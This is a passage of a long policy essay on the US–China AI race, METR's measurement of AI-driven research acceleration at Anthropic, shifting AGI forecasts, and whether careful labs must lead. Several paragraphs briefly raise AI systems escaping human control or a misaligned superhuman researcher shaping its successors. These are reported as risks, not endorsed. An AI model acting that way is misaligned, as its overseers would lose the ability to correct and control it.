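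Chinese government plans have little to do with superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention superintelligence or AGI, according to Transformer. Its aim is to spread AI applications through the economy, and VandeHei gives the target as 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Even that may overstate the ambition, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad usefulness more than superhuman intelligence.

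Chinese developers also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress". Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, lists these as efficiency, adoption and physical integration, such as putting AI into robots.

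Low spending is weaker evidence of Chinese aims than it seems. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so their spending may reflect those limits more than their ambitions. Transformer also cites as evidence that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led push for AGI would require. But Washington has not centralised computing power either, and American companies are racing anyway.

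A state can also repurpose what it has built. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how the Chinese government plans power stations, data centres, chip purchases and the training of researchers together, then has companies compete using these resources. The official slogan is that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. China has twice the energy capacity of the United States. If Beijing decided to pursue superintelligence, it would already have much of the physical equipment.

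The openness of Chinese models is better evidence that China's government does not believe the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything. If it did, it would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best work for Americans to download. This evidence is not conclusive, because giving models away also helps companies that are behind attract users.

Chinese companies have begun to talk about AI more like American ones do. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post gives the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Some prominent scientists in China reject the American route altogether. Zhu Songchun, who heads an institute for general AI in Beijing,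 and Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of computing's Turing Award, think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. There is no single Chinese view, and a company could reach AGI without instruction from Beijing.

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Less than eight weeks earlier, VandeHei had written that China does not worry about "humanity-ending rogue AI". According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative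 an outlet. It may still be only the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst".

The remedies are much milder than the warning, and it is unusual to see a threat to human survival presented without a deadline. On November 27 the journal's website, 求是网, followed up with *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), an article on building a fair system of global AI governance. It demands that AI always remain under human control but does not call for slower development. It recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It also describes governance as a long-term project that nobody can finish in one go.

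People on both sides of the American debate can cite the *Qiushi* article. If Party officials believe that an intelligence explosion is possible, they may decide to cause one before the United States does, or they may equally decide that they need an agreement with the United States, as the only other country that could.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Presidents Xi Jinping and Trump have so far agreed to talk about AI, but to little else that anyone could verify. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards when he visited Washington in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

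The American text describes a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese text an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both names refer to the same subject, because "super intelligence" is Trump's name for all AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own announcement two days after the leaders met.

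Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only concrete example, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's record of the meeting is short. The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the summit.

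The talks count against the idea that China would never discuss limits, but they are poor evidence that it would accept limits that hurt its interests. A country gives up little by promising to keep humans involved in military decisions when nobody can verify the promise, and such a promise would not slow the training of any model.

### Would being first be decisive?

A better model does not dominate anyone by itself. Bauschard, who coaches his readers through the argument as a debater would, complains that people invoke China "as though the word itself completes the impact analysis". To get from a lead in models to a decisive strategic advantage, all of the following would have to happen:

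1. One country's developers reach some very high level of AI before anyone else.
2. Their AI speeds up work on its successors, so the lead grows.
3. The country turns this AI into military or economic power on a large scale.
4. Rivals cannot copy it, defend against it or strike back in time.
5. The people who built the AI stay in control of it.
6. The advantage lasts.

The past two years provide evidence against a growing lead. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within about two to four months on Raschka's measure, partly because knowledge spreads and partly because several companies are always trying to catch up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Meituan, a food-delivery business, so others would remain if one failed.

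Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think the pattern could break. A company that used its strongest model only inside its own laboratory would speed up its research while showing competitors nothing. It would also need enormous numbers of chips to run the AI researchers. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources define a data centre differently and a count ignores size. A three-month lead at the start of such a process might be worth far more than the same lead today. Nobody has observed this process reach the point where rivals could no longer keep up, so it remains a plausible hypothesis.

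Theft could undo such a lead. A trained model is a set of files, so a government that stole them would have the leader's model without doing the research. It would still need chips to run the model at scale, and the stolen model would go out of date. Theft would therefore hurt a leader least if progress were very fast and computing power were scarce, the same conditions in which being first matters most.

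Military and economic power depends on more than AI models. Bauschard writes that producing the AI-driven drones Amodei describes requires minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply chains, among other things. China is strong in most of these. VandeHei reports that it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and will add almost six times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. The Chinese company DJI has over 70 per cent of the global drone market.

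These facts are mainly reasons to doubt that an American lead would be decisive, though people usually offer them as reasons to relax about the race. A Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an equal American one, because China could put better models into factories and weapons sooner. Amodei's drone example therefore works well as a warning about China, but it gives much less support to the hope that a somewhat better American model would decide the race.

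Cyberattacks are an exception, since they need no factories. Bauschard's own example of a serious strategic advantage is a country that can use AI to attack another's weapons and infrastructure while the victim can neither detect the attack nor recover from it. The measured gap between closed and open models is also widest in security. If a lead in models alone could ever be decisive, it would probably be in cyberattacks. But to gain a decisive lead this way, a country would have to disable almost everything at once, including its opponent's nuclear weapons, and be confident that it had succeeded.

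A rival that saw a decisive lead coming could act before it arrived. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might act if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. It could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Chinese leaders would then be acting on a closing-window argument of their own, which becomes more persuasive to them the more convincingly Americans describe AI as decisive. A lead could still be valuable, but trying to get one could cause the war that the lead was meant to prevent.

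Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, in the same essay, that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. The charge is only half fair, because Amodei fears both that China could lose control of its AI and that the Chinese government could stay in control of it. The weak point is the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" a loss of control. If they are wrong about that, an American victory would put an uncontrolled AI in charge of more chips than any other country has, and it would matter little that Americans built it.

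Bauschard's objections don't rule out that several, perhaps all, of these conditions could hold, but they do put the burden of proof on people who treat a decisive strategic advantage as an established fact. It is much easier to defend the smaller claim that a country that falls well behind could lose markets, influence over technical standards and some ability to deter attack. Bauschard accepts this and agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But losing a market is like most other economic failures, and governments don't usually suspend deliberation over those.

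### Speed, export controls or agreement?

The evidence supports the claim that China is close. It partly supports the claim that China has the same goal, since Chinese companies increasingly pursue it but the state's published plans do not include it. The claim that being first would be decisive depends on an uncertain forecast about recursive self-improvement. Moving faster is the right response to a narrow gap only if that forecast is correct and the winners stay in control of what they have built.

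Even so, the narrow gap is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to slow down alone. Amodei proposes waits of 60 to 90 days between models, and the lead on Raschka's measure is 93 days. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and Chinese developers did not wait, the first wait would erase between two-thirds and nearly all of the lead, and the second would erase the rest. The actual loss would be smaller because developers can do other useful work while they wait, and private models may make the lead longer than it looks. But Leavy is right that a country pacing alone gives up part of a lead that is already small.

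Export controls are a way to extend America's lead without speeding up American development. If China has fewer chips, American developers can spend longer on testing and still be ahead, so someone can favour both pacing and export controls. VandeHei describes Nvidia's chips as far better than anything made in China, so the restrictions probably hold Chinese developers back. It is hard to know how much, because nobody can observe the gap that would exist without them. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This at least shows that a company can build a useful model without Nvidia, though developers look for cheap models on OpenRouter, so popularity there isn't a measure of ability.

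Export controls also have drawbacks. They give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and the Chinese government helps by guaranteeing a minimum demand for domestic chips. China has responded with export controls on minerals that American industry needs. The *Qiushi* article argues that unilateral export controls damage trust between the great powers and make cooperation on military AI harder. China has an interest in saying this because it wants the chips, but the argument may still be true. The controls make most sense as a way to gain time, so their value depends on how people use that time.

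A narrow gap is also the best condition for an agreement. A country that is years ahead has little reason to accept limits, and one that is years behind has little to offer in return. When two countries are three months apart, neither can be confident of winning, and each could suffer from the other's accident. But a small violation could then change who leads, which gives both countries more reason to cheat and to fear cheating, so their agreement would need better verification than one between countries that are further apart.

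RAND, an American research organisation, has advised the US government against committing to any one path. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the advice as spending money now to keep options open, including on tools for seeing what AI systems and computing power other countries have, and on technology to verify potential agreements. This work doesn't require trusting Xi or deciding whether superintelligence is near, and it doesn't reduce the American lead. Without it, a president who wanted a deal in a year's time would have no way to enforce one.

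## Is superintelligence imminent, and does that call for haste?

A three-month lead could matter a great deal if AI is already speeding up the research that produces its successors. The best public evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published at least some of their findings on November 5.

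### What METR measured

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment. It calls the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

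The public part of the case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

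The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its speed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while without making it self-reinforcing. METR guesses that AI's own help now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

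Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of research labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people make them faster. Cotra therefore puts the current gain in labour at perhaps ten times, close to the twelve times Anthropic's staff report informally.

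Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This matters more for regulation than for when superintelligence arrives. A company that runs more experiments because AI has made its researchers faster is still speeding up, but a government could slow it by limiting research compute.

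Faster AI research need not lead to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. METR's report made Davidson much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second. The speed-up so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour useless, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Some better algorithms may also appear only in larger training runs.

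### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks is also missing, so readers cannot check one of the most important findings. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

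METR's staff saw the redacted evidence before they drew their conclusions, and they were free to criticise the redactions, so there is little reason to suspect that the evidence contradicts what they published. But it may be weaker than readers imagine, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the data on internal models rule this out.

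### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. By Cotra's summary, the company meets it when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

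In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less confident in a private version that METR read, where it gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the factor-of-two line.

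On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with a document dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judges that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts acceleration that the company only expects, and the filing relies on expectations about future models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, so it adds less to METR's evidence than the words "threshold met" suggest.

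Anthropic and METR have both mainly measured the kind of work AI does best. Developers train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, which suits mathematics and code but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. On November 20 METR published tests that include more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress overall. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that cannot yet tell which questions are worth asking could make researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

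### Forecasts that moved out and back

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone it calls "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI). This falls somewhat short of superintelligence, which would have to exceed the best humans by far.

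They tried several methods:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas and experiments, gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- The group's full simulation gives February 2027, if one keeps only the runs that match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026, which is how the group reads METR's findings.

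The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these methods rely heavily on data from a single company. The simulation's new date also depends on settings that the group had thought very unlikely, in a model that had just failed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at under 4 per cent, and filtering keeps only those few runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion. They say that they published quickly because the subject is urgent, and that the modelling may contain errors.

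The same group had moved its dates the other way during 2025. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They thought that year the most likely, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds of it happening) were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The table gives forecasts by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a co-author. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

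| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: most likely 2027, median 2028 | TED-AI: median 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | TED-AI: median 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | TED-AI: median 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder: median late 2029 | TED-AI: median 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: median mid-2028 | Automated coder: earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: even odds before 2029 | Superhuman AI researcher: later than Kokotajlo |
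| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027 |

The milestones change from row to row, which makes the record harder to judge. Lifland's dates moved later in July 2025, partly because the group had found mistakes in its own model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved the dates earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved them slightly earlier again and conceded "huge weaknesses" in their original method, which extrapolated from the length of the coding tasks that models can complete.

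Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, so such swings are not a sign of carelessness. If the dates always moved in the same direction, however, that would be an error the forecaster could easily have corrected in advance. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* makes the fair complaint that newspapers presented 2027 as a confident prediction when the group had always called itself highly uncertain.

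But the swings show why it is risky to rely on any single date. In January 2026 Lifland gave even odds of TED-AI by 2035. Ten months later he and his co-authors gave it at least a 35 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. A law that takes two years to write would have seemed soon enough under the first forecast and too late under the second. A government that planned around the latest median would have had to redo its plans within the year, so it does better to plan for the whole range of dates, including the early ones.

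Forecasts from outside the group were no steadier. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but that August he reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that it hadn't come. The length of task that models could handle was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, which was a smaller speedup than he had thought possible. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project thus both forecast progress that was too fast, then progress that was too slow. They study much of the same data and comment on the same drafts, so their agreement about 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters would be.

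### The case against planning around a date

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy should not depend on the arrival of superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed the economy. They mean the comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

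They argue that a better model changes little until developers have built products on it, organisations have bought those products and employees have learned to work differently. Benchmarks measure only the improvement in the model. Regulation slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They conclude that even a sudden jump in capability would affect the world gradually, and that institutions could correct problems as they appeared.

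There is decent evidence for this. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan's example of ChatGPT's reasoning models. According to Sam Altman, fewer than 1 per cent of free users and 7 per cent of paying users had been using them on a given day. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs once seemed likely to be among the first lost to AI. Narayanan does not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to this pattern.

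Events in 2026 have counted against his last point. AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers, hospitals or regulators. If the Anthropic staff's estimates are even roughly right, the model changed how they work within months. Recursive self-improvement needs only one or two companies like that, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. Hackers can also start using new models without going through a procurement department.

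Other parts of the view have held up. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding requires much more work. His caution fits METR's finding that AI does not yet do the most important research unaided. Slow adoption also remains a good reason to doubt that a superhuman researcher in 2027 would transform ordinary jobs by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with *AI 2027* in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which also announces a book for 2027, so readers can compare it with that year's events.

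The slowness of institutions can support either side of the argument about haste, though. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI has time to notice its faults, but slow adoption protects people only from harms that come through the institutions adopting it. If a legislature takes ten years to regulate AI, others can misuse it in the meantime.

### From "soon" to a plan

People have drawn three quite different conclusions from forecasts that the superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027 or thereabouts. Even if the date is right, each conclusion needs a further premise.

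Some conclude that they should build faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's first filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning it achieves recursive self-improvement. That is enough to justify haste as a business plan, but it gives the public a reason to want haste only if the rivals will not stop, the winner can control what it builds, and the world is better off if Anthropic wins.

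Lifland and colleagues conclude the opposite and want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Their main premise is that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. They believe a misaligned one would be a terrible designer of its own successors. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself, which weakens the case for racing because the lead would not last. A reader who accepts their date but thinks alignment is going well would have much less reason to want a pause. A reader who accepts both their date and their view of alignment must also believe that enough developers would comply with a pause to support one.

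A third conclusion is to prepare defences. *AI as Normal Technology* puts resilience ahead of nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. The paper recommends audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what each system may access. This approach assumes that harm will come through channels people can watch and interrupt, and that defenders can keep up with attackers. It does not depend on a predicted arrival date, which is an advantage when forecasts shift by years. But an early arrival would still narrow the choice of defences, since one that takes three years to build would not be ready for superintelligence in 2027.

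### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how to respond before the evidence is complete. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for proof, it may be too late for any measure to work.

The dilemma is much worse for some measures than for others. A needless rule that makes companies report their test results creates some paperwork, and a legislature can repeal it. A needless halt to development would do far more harm. METR's report is strong enough to justify measures like the reporting rule today. Justifying a halt would take more, including evidence about alignment that METR was not looking for.

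One way to ease the dilemma is to decide in advance which evidence will trigger which measure. Anthropic's threshold is one such trigger, and its history shows how they can fail. The company wrote the definition, held the data and told the public in August that it had not reached a factor of two, although its private estimate was too close to two to rule out having reached it. Outsiders learned of the discrepancy because Anthropic had given METR access, which no law required.

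Anthropic therefore already has some of the evidence that governments lack. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena it, which would not require anyone to agree first on when superintelligence will arrive. Legislators could read the material in confidence, which would answer the company's worry about helping its competitors. They could at least see why METR found no bottlenecks, though they would not find a date for superintelligence, since METR's staff read much of the material and remained very uncertain.

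## Must careful developers reach the frontier first?

People who expect a superhuman AI researcher soon, and doubt that anybody could control one, have an obvious reason not to build it. Several founders of the leading AI companies had doubts of this kind and went ahead anyway. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. The danger depends heavily on who builds it and how.
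3. Only people who work with the most capable models can study their dangers properly and influence what rivals and governments accept as normal.
4. So careful people should build powerful AI, and do it quickly enough to stay at the frontier.

Somebody will probably build powerful AI eventually, but the first premise supports the conclusion only if others would build it about as soon without careful developers' help. If careful developers bring it forward by two years, everyone else has two fewer years to prepare, and that loss counts against whatever the developers' care achieves.

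Amodei defends the second premise by arguing that the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is plainly right for today's models but less clear for superintelligence, because being careful helps only if somebody knows what to do. Mok (2026) reports in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to solve the problem.

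METR assessed Anthropic without training frontier models itself, which is a partial counterexample to the third premise. If a law guaranteed outsiders the kind of access METR had, careful people would have less reason to build frontier models.

### Four laboratories with the same idea

DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence". One of them, Shane Legg, said the following year that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, and when Google bought the company in 2014 the founders asked for an ethics board. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, started xAI in 2023, saying he would pause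 the most advanced AI if he could but that a pause was unrealistic.

Each group trusted its own judgement more than that of the people already in the field. They can't all have been the most careful, and each new company added to the competition.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also states in the charter that it has to be at the cutting edge itself, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

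The promise addresses a real problem, since a leader with a rival close behind has little time for caution and would have more if that rival stopped to help. But OpenAI reserved the right to decide which rivals were safety-conscious, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, some company may already be close to triggering the promise, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing.

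*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement in 2024. The principles it published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for anyone, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026). In them, OpenAI does expect to work with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a weaker commitment but perhaps a more realistic one.

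### Finishing first or pulling others up

In one version of the argument, careful developers have to finish before careless ones do, and in the other, they have to lead so that rivals copy their standards.

Roger Dearnaley put rough odds on finishing first in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose that things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if the careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. If q is the probability that the careful company wins the race, then:

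chance of a good outcome = 0.6 + 0.2q

A company with a one-in-three chance of winning raises the odds of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent by taking part. But if its presence makes every company hurry, and this lowers the odds by more than 7 percentage points whoever wins, it does more harm than good. Dearnaley's comparison also assumes that somebody will build the AI quickly. If the companies could agree to go slowly, and this raised the odds to 90 per cent, negotiating would be well worth trying even if it would probably fail, provided that a failed attempt did little harm.

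Amodei rejects this version, at least as a description of Anthropic. He defends the second one, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them, and uses its reputation to make them want to. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, which would lead rivals to overestimate its value in recruiting.

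Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the race-to-the-top strategy. A company that is ahead can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field. In October 2026 he called the strategy "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier, and in a November footnote he added that it still works to some extent for one that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses this point to argue that if a company can raise standards from second place, or from a tie for first, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward. The strategy is therefore only a weak reason to be first, though it is a reason to stay close to the front.

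People who have worked at Anthropic describe something closer to the version Amodei rejects. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, in a list of complaints discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says the company itself had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled that comment better.

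Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, thinks the company's view of its purpose changed gradually. According to Zarkesh (2026), *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Someone who believes Anthropic will do more good than its competitors has an altruistic reason for each step. Zarkesh also sees an incentive to think badly of competitors, because the more trustworthy they are, the harder it is to justify racing them.

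### Does Anthropic spend its lead on safety?

A lead is useful for safety only if the leader is willing to lose some of it. Anthropic's best example is Mythos, a class of models it first had in February 2026 but did not release generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei said Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. By October, Anthropic judged that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had months to use Mythos before attackers could get similar capabilities from an open-weight model. If a less careful company had been first, defenders might not have had that time.

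But holding back a release does not stop a company from using the model in its own research, the use that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The measures Amodei announced on November 30 go further. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company is also pausing the general release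 of new advanced models.

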